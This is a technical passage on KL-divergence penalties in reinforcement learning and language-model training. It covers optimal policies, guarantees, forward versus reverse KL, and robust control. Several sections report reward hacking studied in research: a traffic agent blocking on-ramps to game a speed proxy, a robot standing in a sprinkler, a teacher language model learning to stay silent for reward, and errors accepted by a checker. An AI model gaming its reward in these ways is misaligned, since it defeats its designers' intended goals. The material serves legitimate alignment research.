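Small errors also accumulate when an agent learns purely by imitation. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) explain in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that a slightly wrong policy can reach states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors that lead it further away. In their analysis, the worst-case loss of return grows with 1/(1 − γ)² for a given mismatch in action probabilities, but only with 1/(1 − γ) for a given mismatch in occupancy measures.

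### The optimal policy under an action-level penalty

Subtracting c times the expected action KL from J is the same as charging the agent

λ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ)), with λ = c(1 − γ),

at each step. The agent therefore pays for each departure when it happens, and the charges add up in the same way as rewards.

Take a single decision first. If action a has value Q(a), the agent maximises

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖π₀).

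Now define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z = Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

Q(a) = λ log Z + λ log(π*(a)/π₀(a)).

If one substitutes this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and the result is

λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity, which also shows that any other policy scores below the optimum by λ times its KL divergence from π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the original policy with an exponential tilt towards reward.

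With several steps, the value of an action includes the value of the next state, after all future charges:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

v(s) = λ log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The optimal policy in each state is again the prior probability times exp(Q(s,a)/λ), rescaled to sum to 1. The second equation replaces the maximum in Bellman's recursion with a smooth average that favours high values. (It has the form of an exponential utility, but the average is over the prior's actions.)

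This recursion is monotone, because raising the value of a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one. Dynamic programming therefore works, although it fails for variance. The agent also has no reason to change its plan midway, since past penalties don't affect how its remaining options compare.

In the process with a good and a bad state, staying and switching give the same immediate reward, so only the value of the next state matters. The good state is worth 1 more than the bad one. With a prior that moves at random and c = 10, λ is 1, so the odds that the agent's next state is the good one are exp(0.9) to 1. The agent chooses the good state on 71% of its steps, up from 50% under the prior.

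### Risk that the prior already takes

In the safe-or-risky example, the risky action is worth 0.2 more than the safe one at each step, and λ is 0.1c. If the prior gambles with probability q₀, the optimal policy therefore satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (q₀/(1 − q₀)) × exp(2/c).

| Penalty weight c | Prior gambles on 10% of steps | Prior gambles on 50% | Prior gambles on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
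| 1 | 45% | 88% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 100 | 10.2% | 50.5% | 90.2% |

Raising c makes the agent more cautious if the prior is cautious. But under a prior that takes the risky action on 90% of steps, the agent takes it on at least 90% of steps however large c is. At c = 10, the standard deviation of its return is about 1.01, only slightly below the 1.05 it would have if it always took the risky action. A large enough weight on either variance would instead make the agent always choose the safe action.

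A KL penalty can increase risk. If the gamble succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, it earns less on average than the safe action, so a risk-neutral agent never takes it. But with the 90% prior and c = 10, the penalised agent still gambles on 89% of its steps.

The solution for an occupancy penalty looks similar but applies the exponential to whole state-action pairs. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derive both solutions for long-run average reward and note that the theory extends to discounting. In the notation used here, the discounted occupancy solution is proportional to

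d₀(s,a) exp([r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)]/λ),

where the numbers v(s) are those that make d satisfy the flow constraints. They have to be found for all states together, because the charge for visiting a state depends on how often the agent visits it overall.

### Why the optimum moves smoothly

KL(d‖d₀) is convex in d, so subtracting it from the linear J leaves a concave objective, with no false peaks. The expected action KL is also convex in d, which is less obvious because it depends on d through both the state shares and the policy. To check this, write each of its terms as

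d(s,a) log(d(s,a) / (d(s)π₀(a|s))).

The penalty is convex in d because x log(x/y) is jointly convex in x and y, and both x and y are linear in d. Neu and colleagues prove this for average reward by writing the penalty as the gap between a convex function and its tangent. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) derives the same expression for discounted processes.

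The per-step variance has the opposite curvature, which is why some deterministic policy is always optimal under a variance penalty. A KL penalty pulls the optimum away from the corners. In the safe-or-risky example, its slope in q is

log(q/(1 − q)) − log(q₀/(1 − q₀)),

which goes to minus infinity as q approaches 0 and to plus infinity as q approaches 1. An agent at either extreme therefore gains by moving slightly inwards, whatever it gives up in reward. The optimum is where the slope equals 2/c, and a small change in c or in the rewards moves it only slightly.

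*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) shows that for any strongly convex penalty, the optimal policy is the gradient of a dual function of the action values. For the KL penalty, this function is λ log Z, which is smooth.

The agent is therefore less sensitive to small errors in its model. With q₀ = 0.1 and c = 1, an agent that estimates the gamble's success probability at 0.69 gambles on 43% of its steps, and one that estimates it at 0.71 gambles on 48%. Under the per-step variance penalty with c = 9.5, an agent with the lower estimate never gambled, and one with the higher estimate always did.

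The drawback is that the penalised agent never completely gives up an action that the prior takes. If the prior takes an action 1% of the time and the action's value is 3λ below that of the alternatives, the agent still takes it about once in 2,000 steps. That may be too often if the action is fatal.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. For a policy π that gambles on 50% of its steps and a prior π₀ that gambles on 10%, KL(π‖π₀) is 0.511 and KL(π₀‖π) is 0.368. Machine learning papers call the first the reverse KL and the second the forward KL. All the formulas above use the reverse KL.

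The forward and reverse KL differ most when one policy never takes an action that the other takes. Suppose the prior gambles on 10% of its steps and the new policy never does. The reverse KL is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, while the forward KL is infinite. If the prior never gambles and the new policy gambles on 10% of its steps, the two values swap. The reverse KL mainly penalises the agent for adding actions that are rare under the prior, while the forward KL mainly penalises it for dropping actions that the prior takes.

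With q₀ = 0.1 and c = 1, the agent gambles on 59% of its steps under the forward penalty and 45% under the reverse penalty. At c = 10, it gambles on 12% of its steps under either penalty. At c = 0.1, it still plays safe on about 4.5% of its steps under the forward penalty, but only about once in 50 million steps under the reverse penalty.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the objective with a forward KL penalty splits into the usual reward term and an imitation term, which rewards the agent for giving high probability to the prior's actions. Designers can therefore add the penalty by training on samples of the prior's behaviour.

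Experiments on language models have given conflicting results about which direction of the KL divergence works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the forward KL significantly better, because its prior was a rough modification of the current policy and the reverse KL forced the model to imitate the prior's flaws. Each result comes from a single training method, so neither settles the question. But the 2025 paper's explanation suggests that the reverse KL makes more sense when the designer trusts the prior to exclude the right actions as well as to favour the right ones.

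### Actions the prior never takes

If the prior gives an action zero probability, any policy that uses that action has infinite reverse KL. The exponential formula multiplies the prior probability by a finite number, so the action's probability stays at zero. An agent whose prior always chooses the safe option will never gamble, however good the gamble is and however small c is. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that as the weight approaches zero, the recursion becomes ordinary dynamic programming restricted to the actions that the prior can take.

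This is useful if demonstrators avoided the missing action because it was dangerous, but not if there were too few demonstrations to include it. Neu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the prior gives every action some probability.

Giving an action a very small prior probability is not much better than giving it zero. If the prior gambles once in a million steps, c has to fall to about 0.145 before the agent gambles on half of its steps. At that weight, the penalty has little effect where the prior is less extreme. With a prior that gambles half the time, the agent would play safe only once in a million steps.

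A simple remedy is to give every action some probability under the prior. If each action has a prior probability of at least 1%, the action KL in any state is at most log 100, or about 4.6. However, this makes dangerous actions available along with the ones that were merely missing from the data.

A similar problem arises with continuous actions, such as the force applied by a motor, if the prior is too narrow. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². Making σ ten times smaller therefore makes the divergence a hundred times larger for the same difference in means. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that when the variance of a prior learned from demonstrations collapses, training can become unstable and produce a worse policy.

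## What staying close to a prior guarantees and when it fails

An agent under a KL penalty can copy the prior, which incurs no penalty and earns the prior's expected return. Any policy it prefers must therefore have an expected return, minus the penalty, at least as high as the prior's. A variance penalty gives no such guarantee, because the agent may accept a lower expected return to make its rewards steadier. The KL guarantee helps only if the agent can copy the prior and the prior performs well, and it applies to the recorded reward, which may be wrong.

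### The baseline guarantee

Let J* be the expected return of the penalised optimum π*, J₀ the prior's expected return, and K the KL divergence of the optimum from the prior. Copying the prior scores J₀, so

J* − cK ≥ J₀.

Since K is never negative, J* is at least J₀. Rearranging gives K ≤ (J* − J₀)/c, so the gain in return limits how far the agent departs from the prior. The argument works for both action-level and occupancy penalties. Both inequalities hold for any policy with a penalised score of at least J₀, even if it isn't exactly optimal.

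For the exact optimum one can say more. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives an identity for action-level penalties: a policy's score falls short of the best score by the penalty weight times its expected KL divergence from the optimal policy. Applied to the prior itself, this gives

J* − J₀ = c × [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)],

where each divergence is averaged over the states that its first policy visits. The same equation holds for an occupancy penalty, with d* and d₀ in place of the policies. To prove it, take the logarithm of the occupancy solution in the previous section, average it under d* and under d₀, and subtract. The flow constraints make all the terms in v cancel.

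In the safe-or-risky example with c = 1, the prior gambles on 10% of its steps and earns 5.20, while the agent gambles on 45% and earns 5.90. The inequality allows a KL divergence of up to 0.70, and the actual value is 0.41. The difference of 0.29 is the KL divergence in the other direction.

### How far the agent's time can shift

Let B be any set of states, with b the agent's share of time in B and b₀ the prior's. Recording only whether the agent is in B discards information, which can't increase a KL divergence, so

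b log(b/b₀) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − b₀)) ≤ KL(d‖d₀).

As a function of b, the left side is zero and flat at b = b₀. Its second derivative is 1/(b(1 − b)), which is never below 4, so the left side is at least 2(b − b₀)². Therefore

b − b₀ ≤ √(KL(d‖d₀)/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality. In the previous section's example of a machine that one careless step can break, the occupancy KL was 0.559, so the share of time with a broken machine can rise by at most 53 percentage points. The actual rise was 41 points, from 9% to 50%. Solving the first inequality for b instead gives a limit of 50%, which is almost exact.

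An action-level KL has to be divided by 1 − γ before using it in Pinsker's inequality. In the same example it was only 0.007, which becomes 0.7 after the division and limits the rise to 59 points. Without the division, the inequality would suggest a rise of at most 6 points.

These limits use the KL divergence after training, but a designer can also find one in advance. Let w be the gap between the highest and lowest expected reward, and let x be the largest shift in the share of time over all sets of state-action pairs. The gain in return is at most wx/(1 − γ). By the identity above, the gain also equals c times the sum of two divergences, each at least 2x². Hence, for an occupancy penalty,

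x ≤ w / (4c(1 − γ)).

In the safe-or-risky example, w is 0.2, so the limit is 0.5/c. At c = 10, the share of steps on which the agent gambles can exceed the prior's by at most 5 percentage points. The actual rise is 4.98 points, almost the full limit, if the prior gambles on half its steps, but only 1.9 points if the prior gambles on 10% of them. At c = 0.5 or below, the limit is at least 100 points, so it doesn't restrict how often the agent gambles.

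All these limits are weak for rare disasters. Suppose the prior spends a millionth of its time in a catastrophic state and the occupancy KL is 0.5. Pinsker's inequality allows the agent to spend up to half its time there. The sharper inequality allows about 5%, which is still roughly 50,000 times the prior's share.

### Poor priors and changed environments

The guaranteed return is only as high as the prior's own. In the previous section's example, where the prior takes a losing gamble on 90% of steps, the guarantee holds but is almost useless. The prior earns 4.1 and the penalised agent earns 4.11 at c = 10, while always playing safe would earn 5.

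London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied when a prior is worth staying close to. In their problem, a system such as a recommender learns one-step decisions from the logs of an earlier policy, which record rewards only for the actions that policy took. They prove a limit on how far the true performance of a new policy can fall below its estimate. The limit loosens as the KL divergence from a prior grows and tightens as the logs get longer. (The KL divergence here is between distributions over the policy's parameters.)

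In one set of experiments, a penalty that kept the new policy's parameters near those of the logging policy worked better than a standard penalty that pulled the policy towards random choice, whenever the logging policy was better than random. A designer can check this condition from the logs. The first penalty also did about as well as penalizing the variance of the performance estimate, and better on some problems. That variance measures statistical error in the estimate, so the comparison does not show which penalty makes returns steadier.

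A prior may also come from an environment with different transition probabilities. An agent can still copy the prior's action probabilities, so the guarantee still holds for an action-level penalty, but the guaranteed minimum is what the prior earns in the new environment. For an occupancy penalty, there may be no policy that reproduces d₀. The optimum still earns at least as much as the achievable policy closest to d₀, because its penalty is at least as large, but that policy may earn far less than the demonstrators did.

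Suppose demonstrators drove fast on 90% of their steps on a dry road and never crashed. The agent has to drive on ice, where each fast step has a 1% chance of a permanent crash and slow steps are safe. With γ = 0.99 and a very large weight on the action-level KL, the agent copies the demonstrators and spends about 47% of its discounted time crashed. With an occupancy penalty instead, the agent always drives slowly, because the demonstrators spent no time crashed and any fast driving therefore has infinite KL. But if slow driving carries even a tiny risk of a crash, every policy has infinite KL and the penalty can't rank them. Zhang and colleagues tested a less extreme change in conditions on a grid world.

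A prior can also go out of date during training. In the planner-based method of Serra-Gomez and colleagues, the learner can reuse stored planner outputs to save computation, but these come from many earlier versions of the planner and give the policy an inconsistent target. The method therefore fits a separate prior to the stored outputs, which shields the policy from the outdated ones.

### Priors fitted to few demonstrations

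A prior learned from demonstrations is least trustworthy in states the demonstrators never visited. Its variance should be high there, so that the KL penalty is weak and the agent can explore. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, by Rudner, Lu and colleagues, shows that the variance can instead collapse towards zero in those states when a neural network outputs an average action and a variance, and the usual training method fits both to the demonstrations. The prior then becomes falsely certain of poor actions.

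A small variance makes the penalty very strong (see the previous section). To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the average actions at a level that reached 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. With smaller variances, the KL penalty and gradients exploded, and returns collapsed or grew more slowly.

Their most striking test used a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. All the priors had the same average actions, which on their own opened the door about 80% of the time. When neural networks supplied the variance, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. When a Gaussian process supplied it, the agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. (A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain further away from its data.)

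The failed agents did much worse than the prior's average actions. The baseline guarantee rules this out for the penalised optimum, so training must have ended far from that optimum. Keeping the variance above about 0.01 did not help, because the variance has to grow away from the data. On a simulated running robot, a Gaussian process worked as well with one demonstration as with 15. With 15,000 data points, the extra computation lengthened each round of training from 12 seconds to 47.

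### When the recorded reward is wrong

The baseline guarantee covers only the recorded reward, but the limit on shifts in time also protects the true one. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, shifting a share x of the agent's time lowers the true return by at most x/(1 − γ). With recorded rewards in the same range, w is at most 1, so

loss of true return ≤ 1 / (4c(1 − γ)²).

At γ = 0.9 this is 25/c. An occupancy weight of 25 therefore keeps the loss to 1 out of a possible 10, however wrong the recorded reward is. At that weight the agent can shift at most 10% of its time, so it can't improve much on the prior either.

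Developers of language models use KL penalties largely for this kind of protection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The prior is often the language model as it was before this stage. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, staying close to it keeps responses near those the reward model was trained on. It also keeps them near responses whose language is known to be reasonably good.

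Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well this works in five environments, each with a true reward and a flawed proxy for it:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting times. The agent learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved faster.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- The diabetes simulator from the previous section supplied the glucose results.
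- For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot earned true reward for watering tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes looked watered.

They trained each agent on the proxy with five random seeds and a range of penalty weights. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands. The last column uses a different divergence, chi-squared.

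| Environment | Prior | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action KL | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the prior's in all five environments. Every penalty prevented most of that drop. Penalizing the action-level KL barely improved on the prior in the pandemic simulator, whereas penalizing the occupancy KL improved on the prior in every environment where it was tested. These results are somewhat optimistic because the best penalty weight was chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not have.

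The chi-squared divergence is the average of d(s,a)/d₀(s,a) − 1 under d. It uses the ratio itself where KL uses the logarithm, so it penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for it. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the prior, and measure each gain per step, in standard deviations of that reward under the prior. Then

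true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

For example, if r = 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. A designer who knows r can therefore confirm an improvement without seeing the true reward. However, the bound cannot always confirm an improvement that exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct processes in which some policy improves both rewards, but the lower bound is not positive for any policy.

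They also prove that no action-level penalty can guarantee this in general. For any such penalty, including KL divergence with any weight, there is a process in which some policy scores higher than the prior on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The 25/c limit depends on bounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen without a bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

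The result depends on how often the prior produces very high recorded rewards. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that probability is 1/t² for t above 1. A policy could copy the prior except in one response in a thousand, where it picks a response with a reward above 10,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. If it instead does this in one response in 100,000, with rewards above a million, the average rises by as much and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015.

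If the prior's probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ instead, the same method requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either level. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues prove two general results: policies can combine arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence when the tail is heavy, but a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward when the tail is light.

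If the extreme rewards in the heavy-tailed case are errors of the reward model, the penalty fails, because the recorded reward rises sharply while nearly all responses stay the same and their true quality is no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

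They then tested two open reward models. The scores given to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modest gains from extremely unlikely text. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests therefore found no sign of the problem in these reward models in 2024, although later ones may differ. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents it.

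### Learned priors that allow too much

Even with a bounded reward, the guarantee can fail if the prior only imitates demonstrators the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never take a certain action but the imitator takes it 1% of the time, the KL divergence of the demonstrators from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators.

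The neural networks in the door-opening task were overconfident in unfamiliar states. Cohen and colleagues show that an imitator with sensible uncertainty causes the opposite problem. It can't rule out much in a new situation, so it gives some probability to behaviour that the demonstrators would never show, and an agent can exploit this.

The proof is for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with short programs. One explanation is that the demonstrators behave normally until some new event, then maximise the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, this explanation needs only a slightly longer program, and no data from before the event can count against it. Each extra bit halves its initial probability, so an agent that adopts the behaviour after the event adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence per bit.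 Twenty extra bits would add under 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as both the prior and the simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. They limited the KL divergence over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

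With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and silence lets more replies fit into the conversation. The agent used most of its KL budget establishing this pattern early on. After that, staying silent added little KL divergence, because the base model also assigned high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

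A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the prior would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. Silences were no rarer in longer conversations, although the KL divergence per token was lower. The total divergence over a run, rather than the divergence per token, therefore limits this behaviour. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, since Mixtral is not the idealised imitator and silence would be simple whether or not it maximised reward.

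They still prefer KL to the obvious alternative, a limit on total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event). Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the prior is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the prior gives zero probability. They propose a different prior, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL limit of this prior is also within that limit of the demonstrators. No one yet knows how to compute such a prior efficiently, so they could not test it.

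### Why some language-model recipes drop the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. Practice is now more divided, mainly because much training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0. There is then no reward model to exploit, which weakens one of the main reasons for the penalty.

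DAPO, a widely copied recipe from 2025, removes the KL penalty. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that divergence from the initial model is acceptable when the aim is to teach reasoning. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO as its main baseline. Removing the penalty does not necessarily change the model's output distribution at every generation step. *FIPO* cites earlier work by the same group, which found that training left the distribution the same in over 98% of steps.

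Other training recipes keep the KL penalty. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as a common addition to training with verifiable rewards, and *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to limit drift and stabilise training when data are scarce.

*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty for models that reason about images and text. The penalty protected abilities that the reward did not measure. Without it, the model did better at most training steps on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, but it forgot earlier knowledge, its reasoning gradually got worse, and it scored consistently lower on general tests.

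Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with KL penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. Smaller weights gave better results. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where a model learns from responses that older versions of it produced. A small penalty stabilized some of these runs that were unstable without one.

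Shah and colleagues also found that many implementations do not optimise the penalty they are meant to. They compared four common ways of adding the penalty, and only one gave the correct gradient on average. Another had an average gradient of zero, so it added noise without pulling the model towards the prior. The version popularised by GRPO, a standard training algorithm, was stable but in effect penalised the forward KL at each token instead of the reverse KL over whole responses. At a weight of 0.05, the correct version scored 6% higher than GRPO's for one model on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions unlike the training problems. Some of the evidence against KL penalties may therefore apply only to particular implementations.

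### What the penalty does when the checker is wrong

Verifiable rewards can also be wrong, since code may pass the available tests and still fail on other inputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study checkers that accept all correct responses and some incorrect ones. In one of their language-model experiments, the reward rose during training while the share of correct answers fell.

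A KL penalty would prevent that fall at the exact optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) defends the penalty by interpreting this optimum as an updated belief, in which the reward is evidence that reweights the prior's probabilities. If every accepted response earns 1 and every other response earns 0, the reweighting multiplies the probability of each accepted response by the same factor, so the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors stays the same as under the prior.

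Suppose that on some problem the prior gives a correct response 30% of the time, an error that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and a response that it rejects 60% of the time. If the penalty per unit of KL divergence is 0.5, the optimal policy gives correct responses 62% of the time and accepted errors 21% of the time. Without a penalty, a model that produced only accepted errors would earn the maximum reward.

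The penalty can't reduce the errors themselves, though, and in this example they double. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies on the checker alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, because the training record looks the same whichever accepted responses are wrong. The result covers regularisation towards a prior. They propose auditing some accepted responses for true correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses, even when they audited only part of the output.

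## Whether a KL penalty is a form of risk aversion

A KL penalty can protect an agent against errors in its reward, but this is different from making the agent risk-averse. The two are easy to confuse because one formula connects KL divergence with exponential utility, a standard way to express risk aversion. The formula has an optimistic version and a pessimistic version, and an agent penalized for departing from a prior policy is using the optimistic one.

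### The Gibbs formula

Let p₀ be a prior distribution over some options and V(x) the value of option x. Someone may pick any other distribution p, but has to pay c × KL(p‖p₀). The derivation of the optimal policy under an action-level penalty showed that the chooser's score equals c log Z − c KL(p‖p*), where Z is the prior's average of exp(V/c) and p* is the exponentially tilted prior. The second term is at best zero, so

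max over p of [Σₓ p(x)V(x) − c KL(p‖p₀)] = c log Σₓ p₀(x) exp(V(x)/c).

This is the Gibbs variational formula, also named after Donsker and Varadhan. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) takes it from a 1996 paper by Dai Pra and co-authors. *InFlow* (2026), which plans seasonal energy storage, applies it once to the controller's decisions and once to the transitions.

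The right side depends only on the prior and the values. For large c, one can expand the exponential to second order and then use log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. If m is the mean of V under the prior, this gives

c log Σₓ p₀(x) exp(V(x)/c) ≈ m + Var(V)/(2c),

where the variance is also taken under the prior.

In the safe-or-risky example, always-safe is worth 5 and always-risky is worth 7. A prior that gambles on 10% of steps has a mean of 5.2 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36. At c = 10, the approximation gives 5.218, and the exact value is 5.219. The agent reaches the exact value by gambling on about 12% of steps, which raises J to 5.239 but adds a penalty of 0.020.

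So the variance term is a bonus. It measures the spread between the agent's options, and the agent gains from that spread because it can shift towards the better option. Randomness in the risky action's payoff has no effect. If the action paid a certain 0.7 instead of 1 with probability 0.7, the agent would choose the same policy and get the same score, even though the payoff would no longer add variance to its return.

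### When an adversary chooses

Now suppose an adversary picks the distribution to make the agent's value as low as possible, and pays the same charge. Replacing V with −V in the formula gives

min over p of [Σₓ p(x)V(x) + c KL(p‖p₀)] = −c log Σₓ p₀(x) exp(−V(x)/c) ≈ m − Var(V)/(2c).

The right side is a risk-averse exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson applied to Markov decision processes in 1972. For small risks, it acts like a variance penalty with weight 1/(2c). *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) points out that the full expansion also includes all the higher moments of the return. Raising c makes the agent less cautious rather than more, because here c weights the penalty on the adversary.

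In the example, the adversary lowers the value from 5.2 to 5.183 by cutting the share of gambles from 10% to 8.3%. It moves the agent towards the *safe* action because that action earns less on average. Pessimism about one's own actions therefore does not protect against an unlucky gamble.

KL divergence can still be useful to a learner whose value estimates are unreliable. Smirnova and colleagues evaluate a policy using the action probabilities that give the lowest value within a small KL divergence of the policy's own, which gives a lower bound on the policy's value. They shrink the allowed divergence as the agent gains experience of a state, so the evaluation becomes less pessimistic and learning converges to the optimal policy.

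### Luck in the environment

To make the agent averse to bad luck, the adversary has to control the environment's probabilities. Suppose it can change the gamble's success probability at each step and pays λ per unit of KL divergence. Each gamble is then worth

−λ log(0.3 + 0.7 exp(−1/λ)).

At λ = 1 the gamble is worth 0.584, still more than the safe option's 0.5. At λ ≈ 0.59 the two options are worth the same. The adversary lowers the success probability from 0.7 to 0.3, which adds a KL penalty of 0.2, so the gamble is worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. At any lower λ, the agent always chooses the safe option.

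The table compares the two uses of the formula at a price of 1 per step, which corresponds to c = 10.

| What may change | Value with no change | Changed in the agent's favour | Changed against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions, starting from 10% risky | 5.2 | 5.219 | 5.183 |
| The gamble's success probability under always-risky, starting from 70% | 7 | 7.90 | 5.84 |

An ordinary KL penalty on the policy belongs in the first row (changes in the agent's favour), while something close to a variance penalty appears only in the second (changes against the agent).

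The difference between a KL penalty and risk aversion is clearer in the process with a good and a bad state. Always staying and always switching have the same J and the same occupancy KL from a prior that moves at random, but their return variances are 25 and 0.07. If an adversary can change the distribution over whole runs, including the starting state, subject to a penalty of 10 times the KL divergence from the original distribution, always staying is worth 3.80 and always switching is worth 5.00. The variance approximation gives 3.75 and 5.00.

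Unlike variance, exponential utility never penalises an option for yielding more reward, and it fits Bellman's recursion. Su notes that it is the only risk measure based purely on the distribution of outcomes that has the tower property, which means that evaluating a gamble over gambles in stages gives the same result as evaluating it all at once.

If one applies exponential utility to the whole discounted return, discounting multiplies both the size of a surprise t steps ahead and the agent's effective aversion to it by γᵗ. To second order, the penalty is then the return variance divided by 2c, which weights Sobel's one-step surprises by γ²ᵗ. If the adversary's KL penalty instead has the same coefficient λ at every step, the weights are γᵗ, so later surprises count for more. This second version has a recursion that doesn't change over time, but it no longer approximates the variance of the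 return.

### Robust control and the KL budget

Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, derive the version with a constant KL coefficient from a different assumption. Their decision maker distrusts the transition model but isn't averse to risk. To find a policy that still performs well if the model is wrong, the decision maker imagines an adversary who can replace the model but is penalized for departing from it. This is a form of robust control. When the penalty is proportional to KL divergence, the resulting Bellman equation is the same as that of a decision maker who trusts the model and is averse to risk.

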